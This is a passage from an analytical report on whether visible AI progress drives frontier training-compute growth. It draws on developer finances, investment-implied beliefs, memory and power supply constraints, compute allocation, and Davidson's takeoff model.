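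| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10.6 billion | 1.6 | Press reports, by addition |

Less data is available from before 2025. OpenAI has disclosed that its data center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Anthropic's revenue is usually given as a run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. Epoch AI puts the run rate at $9 billion at the start of 2026, after roughly tenfold growth in 2025, which implies about $0.9 billion at the end of 2024. It reached $30 billion by the end of March 2026, and press reports said it was approaching $45 billion in May. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) gives the company's own figure for October 31 as $81 billion.

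Run rates exceed annual revenue when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). That was about half its run rate at the end of the year.

Anthropic calls revenue per dollar of compute its "compute efficiency". In the second quarter of 2026, it had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute for research, training and serving customers, a ratio of about 2.1. Revenue had grown nearly 15-fold in a year and compute costs fourfold, so the ratio a year earlier was about 0.56.

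A high ratio means that demand ran ahead of Anthropic's plans, so it shouldn't be read as a return on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, costs didn't rise when demand surged because the company had bought the capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The ratio fell to about 1.6 in the third quarter, when new capacity arrived. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports an additional $5 billion in compute costs for that quarter, which would bring the total to about $10.6 billion, a little above Epoch AI's figure of nearly $10 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one.

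Orders for future capacity are a better test of the revenue explanation than current spending, and they support it. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in the middle of 2026. Over roughly the same months, its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to about $46 billion. Both grew about fivefold. But Anthropic also raised $65 billion from investors in late May, which may have helped it sign the contracts.

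A deal with xAI also supports this view. xAI's Colossus data centers in Memphis are among the industry's most conspicuous displays of scale. But in 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips, for up to $15 billion a year, along with part of Colossus 2. Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. xAI hadn't given up on scale, since it was still planning a large expansion of Colossus 2.

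### What managers must believe

Revenue so far can't explain spending on the present scale, so the revenue explanation must also rely on expected sales. Anthropic's commitments for compute and infrastructure total about $900.9 billion, or eleven years of revenue at its October pace. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by another quarter to cover those alone. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 70% of the value of seven large contracts is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay that share even if sales fall short.

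In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, finance researchers Wachter and Wachter (2026) use such spending to infer managers' beliefs. They study Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, whose combined capital spending was $155 billion in 2022 and totals about $2.45 trillion for 2024–2027. They assume that chips and data centers lose about 25% of their value each year and that investors require a return of about 15%, so each dollar of this capital has to earn about 40 cents a year. At those rates, the five firms would own about $2.2 trillion of this capital by the end of 2027 and would have to earn around $860 billion a year from it.

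Wachter and Wachter argue that sensible managers would spend this much only if they expected AI to become much more productive. If managers are wrong, they write, the spending would be the largest misallocation of capital in history. In their model, AI has a small chance each year of a boom, a sudden jump in productivity, and firms want more capital after one. They estimate the size of the boom in three steps:

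1. Before the boom, firms only replaced what wore out. At 25% a year, capex of $155 billion implies a stock of $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion.
2. After the boom, they expand this stock to its new level in one year and replace what wears out in the next three. If the new level is *b* times the old one, total capex over the four years is $620 billion × (1.75*b* − 0.75).
3. Setting this equal to $2.45 trillion gives *b* ≈ 2.7.

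So managers are investing as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive. The required return doesn't affect this figure, because it lowers the capital that firms want by the same proportion before and after the boom. It affects only how much the investment has to earn.

About three-quarters of the $2.45 trillion is forecasts and estimates for 2026 and 2027, so Wachter and Wachter are partly inferring the forecasters' beliefs. They also list reasons why managers might be too optimistic. In the late 1990s, telecom firms laid fiber-optic cable for demand that didn't come. Scaling laws might break down. Each firm's investment might also be reasonable given what the others invest, even though together they build too much. This last possibility is closer to the rivalry in the feedback view than to a response to customers.

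Even if the estimate is right, it measures the size of the belief but doesn't show where the belief came from. Capex would look the same whether a manager had studied sales data or panicked after watching a rival's launch.

In the model, firms also invest more when another boom becomes more likely. With Wachter and Wachter's figures, raising that chance from zero to 50% would make firms want nearly 80% more capital, even before productivity rose. They accept that this may explain some of the capex for 2024–2027. A demonstration that persuaded managers that a boom was likely could therefore raise spending a great deal, even if it brought in no new customers.

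### Spending that came before the sales

Anthropic bought much of the compute that produced its 2026 revenue for customers it expected but didn't yet have. If it bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, it ordered most of what it used in the second quarter of 2026 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was about $0.8 billion. The capacity it was ordering would later cost $5.6 billion a quarter, seven times as much, although that figure includes some capacity it added at short notice as demand grew.

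OpenAI couldn't have paid for its expansion out of sales either. Its 2025 compute bill exceeded its revenue, and its operating loss was $20.92 billion. The $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026 was nearly four times its 2025 revenue.

Cunningham and colleagues write that AI labs' budgets rest largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. They suggest that "output" in their model could stand for a lab's whole budget, including both sales and fundraising. With that reading, their loop includes the financial mechanism Gwern described, in which capable models attract funding. They would like to know how the cost of raising money changes as models improve, but they have no credible estimate.

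By 2026, Anthropic relied less on investors' money to pay its current bills. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of the year, according to Tully. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had spent little of what investors gave it. But a company with that much cash can sign contracts that a supplier might otherwise refuse, so the money may have supported Anthropic's expansion without being spent. In November, Anthropic raised another $107.3 billion, including a private sale of shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That is more than six times its third-quarter revenue.

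Amazon and Google also complicate the accounts, because they invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models to their own customers. If Amazon puts money into Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's chips, the purchase depends on what Amazon expects of the future, not on what Anthropic's customers are paying.

All this spending depended on expected revenue, and demonstrations help shape that expectation. An investor in 2023 had little sales history to go on but had seen what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do. If those models raised the investor's sales forecast, and the forecast led to an investment, the revenue explanation and the feedback view describe the same event. The two differ only if the investor would have made much the same forecast without seeing the models.

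### Confidence without publicity

That claim is more plausible for people inside a company than for outsiders. A developer can test a model with its own staff before releasing it and use scaling laws to predict how a larger one will perform. It also knows how much customers use its products and which of them are asking for more. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. A manager who turns customers away has a good reason to order chips, even if nobody outside the company knows about the shortage.

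Meta's recommender systems show that a firm can buy a lot of compute based on evidence that outsiders can't see. These models choose which posts and ads people see, and outside estimates suggest they used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. Few people outside the company know how large the models are. Meta can measure whether people spend more time on its apps when it improves them, and it credits AI recommendations with much of the recent increase in time spent. This evidence concerns compute in general, not the largest training runs, but the same business reasoning applies to a chatbot or coding agent with paying users.

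Investors can also learn about sales without public display. Anthropic raised its $65 billion five months before it published full accounts. Investors in a round that large normally see the company's finances in private, and those figures could justify a large investment even if the public knew nothing about the company's compute.

Still, private evidence, such as a developer's own sales records, is best for predicting demand for products that already exist. A developer that orders compute 18 months ahead is betting on models it hasn't trained, for customers who haven't tried them. Sales records are less useful for that decision than for planning next month's capacity, and a new developer without customers has none. Demonstrations probably influenced spending most in the first years after GPT-3, when there were few sales to study, and less once developers had billions of dollars in revenue.

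Investors may also be responding to news about sales rather than training compute. When Anthropic's revenue run rate passed $30 billion, people learned that customers were paying for AI, which is a reason to invest whether or not training runs are getting larger. If rivals and investors respond mainly to figures like that, publicity does speed up spending, but mainly through news of revenue rather than visible growth in training compute.

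## The view that cost, supply and allocation limit any feedback

On this view, cost, supply and allocation determine how fast frontier training compute grows, and more enthusiasm has little effect. Publicity and revenue can make a developer want a larger training run, but the run may cost more than anyone will pay, or the chips, memory or power may not be available for years. A developer that does get the chips may use them for customers and experiments instead.

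Most of the writers who make these arguments were asking how long compute growth could last, not whether publicity speeds it up. This report is therefore partly reconstructing what their work implies about feedback.

### Budgets

OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute" reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford that:

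1. The largest experiment at the time was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind. Carey put its cost at about $10 million, including preparatory experiments.
2. The price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, far too slowly to offset the growth in compute. By his calculation, the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
3. He assumed that the US government could spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment. That is about the share it spent on the Manhattan Project.
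4. Going from $10 million to $200 billion takes 4.3 tenfold increases, so the trend could last another 5 to 6 years.

Carey set the ceiling for private companies at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. Companies would reach that ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and even new hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would delay that by only 3 or 4 years.

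His footnotes mistake 0.97 years per tenfold increase in compute for 0.97 tenfold increases per year. With that corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and the government reaches its ceiling after 4.5 to 5.5 years. The correction doesn't affect his conclusion.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, priced the same trend at Google's cloud rates. At those rates, a petaFLOPS-day, the work a computer does in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, cost about $450. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, which would cost $1.65 million if the chips ran constantly at full speed, though Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was more realistic. They then extended the trend, in which they estimated that compute doubled every 3.4 months.

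| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend line | Something that cost about as much |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | – |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's GDP |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP | – |

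Cheaper computing barely changes these dates. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP in May 2027, eleven months later than without that improvement. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years.

The trend did break, and actual costs are far below the extrapolations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the middle of those ranges gives $400–500 million. The largest known run in 2025 therefore cost about one-fortieth of Carey's private ceiling and one four-hundredth of his government ceiling.

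So growth slowed well before anyone ran out of money, which means Carey's ceilings don't explain the slowdown. He had allowed for this by calling his figures upper bounds. Lohn and Musser were more accurate in predicting the compute for a single model, GPT-4. They guessed that it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 actually took about half that much compute.

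Budget ceilings also rise, and demonstrations can raise them if they persuade investors and managers to spend more. In 2018, $20 billion was a technology giant's entire research budget, but OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Only the size of the economy sets a limit that enthusiasm can't change. If the cost of a training run started at $500 million in 2025 and grew 3.5x a year, it would reach 1% of US GDP, now a little over $300 billion, in about five years. In 2018, Carey thought the limit was five or six years away.

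If spending grew faster, it would reach the limit sooner. If demonstrations made costs grow fivefold a year, a training run would cost 1% of GDP after four years instead of five.

### A steep trend as bad news

A published trend can also discourage investment. When OpenAI published its compute trend, people already knew how much AI had improved. Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that if they had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they must have overestimated both the returns to it and how long the growth could continue.

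Suppose an investor believes that a decade of AI progress took a 100-fold increase in compute, and expects the next decade's progress to take another 100-fold increase. The investor then learns that the true increase was 10,000-fold. Repeating the same progress now looks 100 times as expensive.

Garfinkel thought this pessimistic reading was the natural one. He noted that in other fields, people usually see rapidly rising research spending as a cause for concern. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more on research while the pace of new drugs has stayed about the same. He was criticizing the idea that OpenAI's trend made very capable AI more likely to arrive soon, and he didn't discuss investment. But if investors reason as he did, a chart of compute growth should make them more cautious.

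Garfinkel's argument is weaker for other kinds of demonstration. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported better results alongside a larger run, so readers learned about the benefits as well as the cost. Investors could also see from scaling laws in advance that returns diminish, so a steep trend in compute would surprise them less. The argument therefore counts mainly against the idea that a trend line by itself attracts money.

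### Longer waits for larger clusters

Even a developer with enough money has to wait for suppliers to build the compute it orders. Epoch AI argues that this lead time grows with the size of the project, and that it will slow the growth of developers' compute stocks. An order of around $30 billion may require chip makers to install new equipment in existing factories, which takes about two years. An order of around $300 billion may require new factories, which take four to five years each.

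Epoch AI also argues that returns are too uncertain for investors to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so they pay for part of it, wait to see what it earns and then decide about the next part. If each part takes longer to build, investors also wait longer for evidence of returns.

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. In 2025, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

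A simple calculation comes close to both dates. It starts with a stock of $15 billion in mid-2025, which grows in steps of 2.2x. Each step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so it takes about four months longer than the one before.

| Step | Compute stock | Date if every step takes a year | Date if each step takes four months longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 billion | Mid-2026 | Late 2026 |
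| 2 | $73 billion | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 3 | $160 billion | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 4 | $351 billion | Mid-2029 | Late 2032 |
| 5 | $773 billion | Mid-2030 | Mid-2035 |

The delays add up to five years because each step has to wait for the one before it. Growth also slows, from 2.2x a year to about 1.3x during the last step.

The same thing would happen in a feedback loop driven by demonstrations. If each demonstration led developers to double their compute, and doubling took six months, compute would grow fourfold a year. If doubling took two years, compute would grow only about 1.4 times a year, even if people responded to each demonstration just as strongly.

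Longer lead times slow growth if developers wait for the results of one expansion before they order the next, but only postpone it if orders overlap. Anthropic, for example, bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, when its sales were a small fraction of what they later became. Epoch AI acknowledges that its argument assumes investors have to see a product in use before they can judge its returns, and that better benchmarks might let them judge sooner.

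It also allows that each tenfold increase might add only four months, which would cut the total delay in the table from five years to less than two. Developers can sometimes build much faster than usual. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although Epoch AI would have expected it to take one to two years.

So far, OpenAI's spending hasn't slowed. Its planned budget for 2026 was about three times that of 2025, more than the 2.2x that Epoch AI extrapolated. Higher chip rental prices probably account for part of the increase.

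### The longest useful training run

More money can't extend training runs indefinitely, either. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* describes the trade-off behind the nine-month limit on useful runs. A researcher with a deadline can start early and train for longer, or start late with better hardware and algorithms.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3x a year and that a dollar buys 1.35x more computing power each year. Together, these make a month of training about four times as effective if it starts a year later. For a run that lasts *L* years and has to end on a fixed date, this gives:

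effective compute ∝ *L* ÷ 4.05^*L*

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. It is highest when the length of a training run, *L*, is 1 ÷ ln(4.05) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. A twelve-month run reaches no more effective compute than a six-month run that ends on the same day, because the shorter run starts with better technology.

The limit on the length of a training run depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved 6x a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall to less than six months. A boom in AI investment that sped up research would therefore make long runs less worthwhile.

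This limit had not constrained any developer by the time of GPT-4.5, whose training run probably lasted three to five and a half months. A member of Epoch AI, commenting on the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, wrote that large runs such as Llama 3's often took up to 90 days. The commenter still thought the argument gave a compelling upper bound, but added that developers have other reasons for choosing how long to train.

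### Memory and power in 2026

In late 2026, memory was the clearest shortage. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. SK hynix (2026), a South Korean company that makes both, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. According to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), citing Reuters, SK hynix has almost half of the HBM market and says demand for its HBM is twice what it can deliver.

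Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* reports that the company has signed long-term contracts with 14 large customers and considers its output effectively sold out for three years. Contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, so the claim is more than a sales pitch, even though memory makers gain when customers believe in a shortage and worried customers may ask for more than they need.

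The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects a shorter shortage. He expects the worst to last through mid-2027 and thinks supply and demand are unlikely to balance before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

In the meantime, extra spending on memory has mostly gone to higher prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, for the third quarter of 2026. DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, but the quantity of memory shipped rose only about 4% in the quarter. Although the two increases may not cover the same period, price clearly accounts for most of the revenue growth, since the contract price of a standard memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

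The same could happen to investment planned for 2027. Kim reports in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns* that the South Korean brokerage expects the largest cloud companies to raise their AI infrastructure spending by 60%, to $1.3 trillion, and memory's share of that spending to rise from 40% to 57%. If so, spending on everything other than memory would rise by only 15%, from about $490 billion to $560 billion. KB Securities was recommending memory makers' shares at the time, so its estimate should be treated with caution. But if it is even roughly right, most of the extra money will go to memory makers, and developers will get far less new computing power than the 60% increase suggests.

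A shortage affects some buyers more than others. TechRadar reports that shipments of phones and PCs fell about 20% as their makers competed with data centers for memory. AI developers can also take computing power from one another or from other cloud customers, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. So a developer that raises a lot of money after an impressive demonstration may be able to expand even if the world's supply of chips doesn't grow.

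*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the AI 2027 scenario, predicted this kind of concentration. It projected that HBM and advanced packaging, which connects memory to processors, would limit growth in AI chip production to 1.65x a year. With better chips, the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25x a year. The leading developer's compute would grow 3.4x a year because its share would also rise. Dean predicted a stock equal to 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million sold by then.

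AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows only until they hold most of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require global AI capex to more than double every year from around $1 trillion, which would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

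There is less evidence that power is holding developers back. Large US power plants have taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI expects AI companies to need two to three. But OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12, its capacity would still grow 2.5x a year. Newer chips also perform more computation per watt, so OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year while its power capacity grew threefold.

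Developers can also spread one run over several sites. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5 because no single one had enough compute. Lohn and Musser had thought that moving data between thousands of processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, but OpenAI managed to do it even between clusters.

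Shortages also lead suppliers to expand, so enthusiasm for AI does produce more chips. SK hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit and plans to speed up its expansion. Such high prices make another factory an obvious investment, and contracts of up to five years make it safer. Dean notes that manufacturers increased both HBM and advanced packaging capacity about 2.5-fold in 2024.

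But new supply arrives slowly. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that a new $13 billion SK hynix plant won't start production until 2030. Money that a demonstration attracts in 2026 may therefore raise prices first and training compute only years later. Demand may have fallen by then, and Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that today's investment could lead to overcapacity. A glut would hurt memory makers but make large training runs cheaper, so the investment could still increase training compute after the enthusiasm behind it had faded.

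### What developers do with their chips

Training a new model is only one use for a developer's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. These figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include projections for the last few months of the year.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that 9.6% of the $5 billion, or about $480 million, went to final training runs, which produce the released models. That was about 7% of OpenAI's total spending on compute in 2024. The rest of its research compute went to experiments, artificial training data and models that it never released.

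Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These estimates have wide margins of error, and much of MiniMax's figure comes from a guess about one video model. They also measure dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending.

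A popular product brings in money for more chips, but serving its users can reduce the share of compute left for research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's total spending on compute grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, but about half of that spending went to inference, and research spending grew only about 1.6-fold, to around $8 billion.

Research can also move away from large training runs. Dean expected that by the end of 2027 the leading developer would use only about 20% of its compute for training runs, with 35% going to experiments and another 20% to generating training data.

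### Why GPT-5 was smaller

GPT-5 is the best-documented case of a developer choosing a smaller training run while it was adding chips quickly. Language models first learn to predict text in pre-training. Developers then improve the models' behavior and their skill at particular tasks in post-training. Until 2024, pre-training typically took about 100 times as much compute as post-training.

Around September 2024, researchers found much better ways to use compute in post-training, which led to reasoning models such as o1. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its simplified example, spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on conventional post-training achieves about as much as spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods.

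Tripling post-training added little to the total cost of a run but helped at least as much as tripling pre-training, so OpenAI had good reason to focus on post-training. It could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long. Post-training on that scale needed more experiments and more high-quality data than OpenAI had, and experiments on a large model are slow and expensive.

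OpenAI was also in a hurry. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and many people had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. In Transformer's article on large models, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. He calls this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier generations, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone, twice Grok 4's total training compute.

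If this account is right, a rival's success helped make OpenAI's next training run smaller, whereas under the feedback view, seeing a rival's progress should lead a developer to spend more on training. The model OpenAI had to beat was good but not especially large, and the quickest way to beat it was to post-train a smaller model. The lesson a developer draws from a rival's model depends on what it thinks made that model good. Epoch AI infers OpenAI's reasons from outside the company, so they are less certain than the drop in training compute itself.

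Other developers also held back on training compute. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but they didn't always produce the best models. For instance, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most of the best models without clearly beating its rivals.

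Epoch AI didn't expect this to last. By one estimate, developers could scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would double the cost of the whole run. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also pointed out that developers had kept adding chips while their training runs grew slowly, so they had enough chips for a much larger run.

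That room weakens the case that supply limits the feedback. Unless safety concerns or other work get in the way, a developer can move chips from experiments to training within months, without waiting for new chips, so a demonstration that convinced it to try a larger run could have a quick effect. How long this could continue depends on how fast the developer's compute stock grows. Suppose final runs take 7% of its compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, and it wants training compute to grow fivefold a year. If its stock only doubles each year, the share for final runs has to rise to 18% after one year, 44% after two and more than 100% after three. Epoch AI similarly expected that developers could sustain fivefold growth for another one to two years if investment in compute slowed. If the stock keeps quadrupling, the share has to grow by only a quarter each year, and the developer could continue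 for about a decade.

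## Whether a feedback sustains growth or accelerates it

People who see compute growing may spend more and so add to its growth. Whether growth keeps speeding up as a result depends on how much of one year's growth carries over into the next because people saw it.

### A small model of the feedback

The model below is an invented illustration, and its numbers aren't estimates of anything:

next year's growth = *a* + *k* × this year's growth

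Growth here means the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so 2.2x a year is 0.8 and 5x a year is 1.61. The constant *a* is the growth that would happen even if nobody saw it, for example because of revenue or better chips. The constant *k* is the share of this year's growth that visibility adds to next year's growth.

Suppose *a* is 0.8 and nobody outside the AI companies notices the growth until the end of year 1. The table shows how fast compute then grows for different values of *k*.

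| *k* | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2x | 2.2x | 2.2x | 2.2x | 2.2x | 2.2x |
| 0.4 | 2.2x | 3.1x | 3.5x | 3.7x | 3.7x | 3.8x |
| 0.8 | 2.2x | 4.2x | 7.0x | 10.6x | 14.7x | 55x |
| 1 | 2.2x | 5.0x | 11.0x | 24.5x | 54.6x | No limit |

With *k* at 0.4, growth settles at 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1.33, or 3.8x a year. Four years at 3.8x instead of 2.2x give more than eight times as much compute. The growth rate keeps rising only if *k* is 1 or more, meaning that growth in one year causes at least as much growth in the next. The revenue loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe has a similar threshold at a strength of 1.

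Even a fairly weak feedback looks like acceleration in its first years. With *k* at 0.4, the yearly multiple rises from 2.2 to 3.5 within two years, and someone who stopped measuring there might expect it to keep rising. A few years of accelerating growth are therefore weak evidence that *k* has reached 1. Nor could *k* stay at 1 for long, because compute would have to grow 55-fold in the fifth year, far more than chip makers could supply.

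A single surprise also changes growth only temporarily. Suppose growth has settled at 1.33, or 3.8x a year, and a spectacular launch adds 0.5 to it for one year. Growth is 0.2 above normal the next year, then 0.08, and soon returns to 1.33. The extra growth adds up to 0.83, so compute stays about 2.3 times as high as it would have been without the launch. Without the feedback, it would be 1.65 times as high.

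Steady growth is compatible with almost any *k* below 1. If compute has been growing at a steady 5x a year, it might have grown 3.6x a year without visibility if *k* is 0.2, 2.6x if *k* is 0.4, or only 1.4x if *k* is 0.8. We could learn more about *k* from the years after an unusual jump, because they show how quickly growth returns to normal.

If a steep trend discourages investors, as Garfinkel's argument implies, *k* is negative and visibility slows growth. In this model, if long lead times make the response take two years instead of one, growth still settles at 3.8x but takes about twice as long to get there.

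### Davidson's wake-up

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes an investment response of this general kind. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson used the model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) to 100%. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute.

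In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, investment changes pace at "wake-up", when people recognize AI's economic potential and start to invest more. The simulation sets wake-up at the point when AI could automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson values 1% of those tasks at roughly $500 billion a year, so 6% would be worth about $3 trillion a year.

AI's capabilities, rather than the compute used to train it, would therefore trigger wake-up. In the investment chapter of his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expects governments, technology companies and militaries to wake up at the latest when AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year. He thinks they will probably do so much earlier, because "impressive demos" will make AI's potential obvious.

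After wake-up, Davidson assumes that everyone expands as fast as is physically possible. He splits the growth of the largest run into two parts:

1. The number of chips in the world grows about 1.25x a year. He got this figure by averaging the growth he expected from three rough precedents: the revenue of the chip manufacturer TSMC, munitions output in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory.
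2. The share of the world's computing power that goes into the largest run grows about 2.1x a year, until that run uses 10% of everything the world's chips could compute in a year. A developer could reach 10% by using 30% of the world's computing power for four months.

Together these give growth of about 2.6x a year. Davidson calls his numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and they aren't entirely consistent. Elsewhere in the chapter, he guesses that the share could grow tenfold every two years, which would bring the total to about 3.7x a year. He also counts chips rather than dollars and ignores the rise in chip prices that a boom would cause.

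| Period in the model | Growth of the largest run, before better chips and algorithms |
|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | About 2.1x a year, or 400-fold in total |
| From 2030 to wake-up | As fast as the world's supply of chips |
| First years after wake-up | About 2.6x a year |
| Once the largest run reaches its maximum share | About 1.25x a year |

If wake-up comes before 2030, growth rises only from 2.1x to 2.6x, and after some years it falls well below its original rate. In the small model, Davidson's wake-up is a large shock that lasts several years, rather than a *k* of 1 or more.

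The burst lasts longer if the largest run starts with a smaller share of the available compute. Epoch AI's estimate of chip sales implies that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10^29 FLOP by running nonstop at full speed for a year. Training Grok 4 used less than 0.1% of that. The share could therefore grow more than a hundredfold before it reached Davidson's limit. At 2.1x a year, that would take a little over six years.

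Based on Epoch AI's measurements, chip numbers and training time have together grown about 2.6x a year since 2018. Davidson expected growth about this fast only after wake-up. Either investors woke up long before AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks, or his estimate of growth before wake-up was too low. He knew growth had been faster in the past, estimating that the largest run's share of AI chips grew about 4.5x a year from 2012 to 2018, but he thought spreading a run over many more chips would become harder.

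Davidson also estimated the effect of investment alone. In a simplified version of the model, he ignored the useful work that AIs could do, as if developers "just used them for demos". Effective compute then grows about 5x a year at first and about 2.5x later, and takes eight years to grow 10,000-fold. In the full model, which includes more delays, the same growth takes about twelve years without automation and about five when automation lets AI speed up research and production.

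So growth slows in the version where AI contributes only demonstrations. The acceleration in Davidson's model comes from AI doing useful work, which matters little at first. He estimates that automation has a significant effect on the supply of chips, relative to rising human investment, only once AI has automated around 45% of cognitive tasks. For chip design and algorithms, the figure is about 25%.

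A footnote in the chapter comes closer to the feedback view. Davidson points out that scaling up early leaves less room for a sudden jump later, when AI is more capable. But he cautions that scaling up now might itself cause wake-up and bring advanced AI forward by many years. He doesn't estimate how likely this is.

### An assumed response

Davidson's model assumes that investors will respond to demonstrations, so it can't show that they will. He doesn't derive investment from the profits firms expect, but has it grow faster once enough important people have woken up. Answering questions about his work, he called this a significant weakness. He also acknowledged that AI companies might capture so little of the value they create that they couldn't pay for training runs much above $5 billion, even after wake-up.

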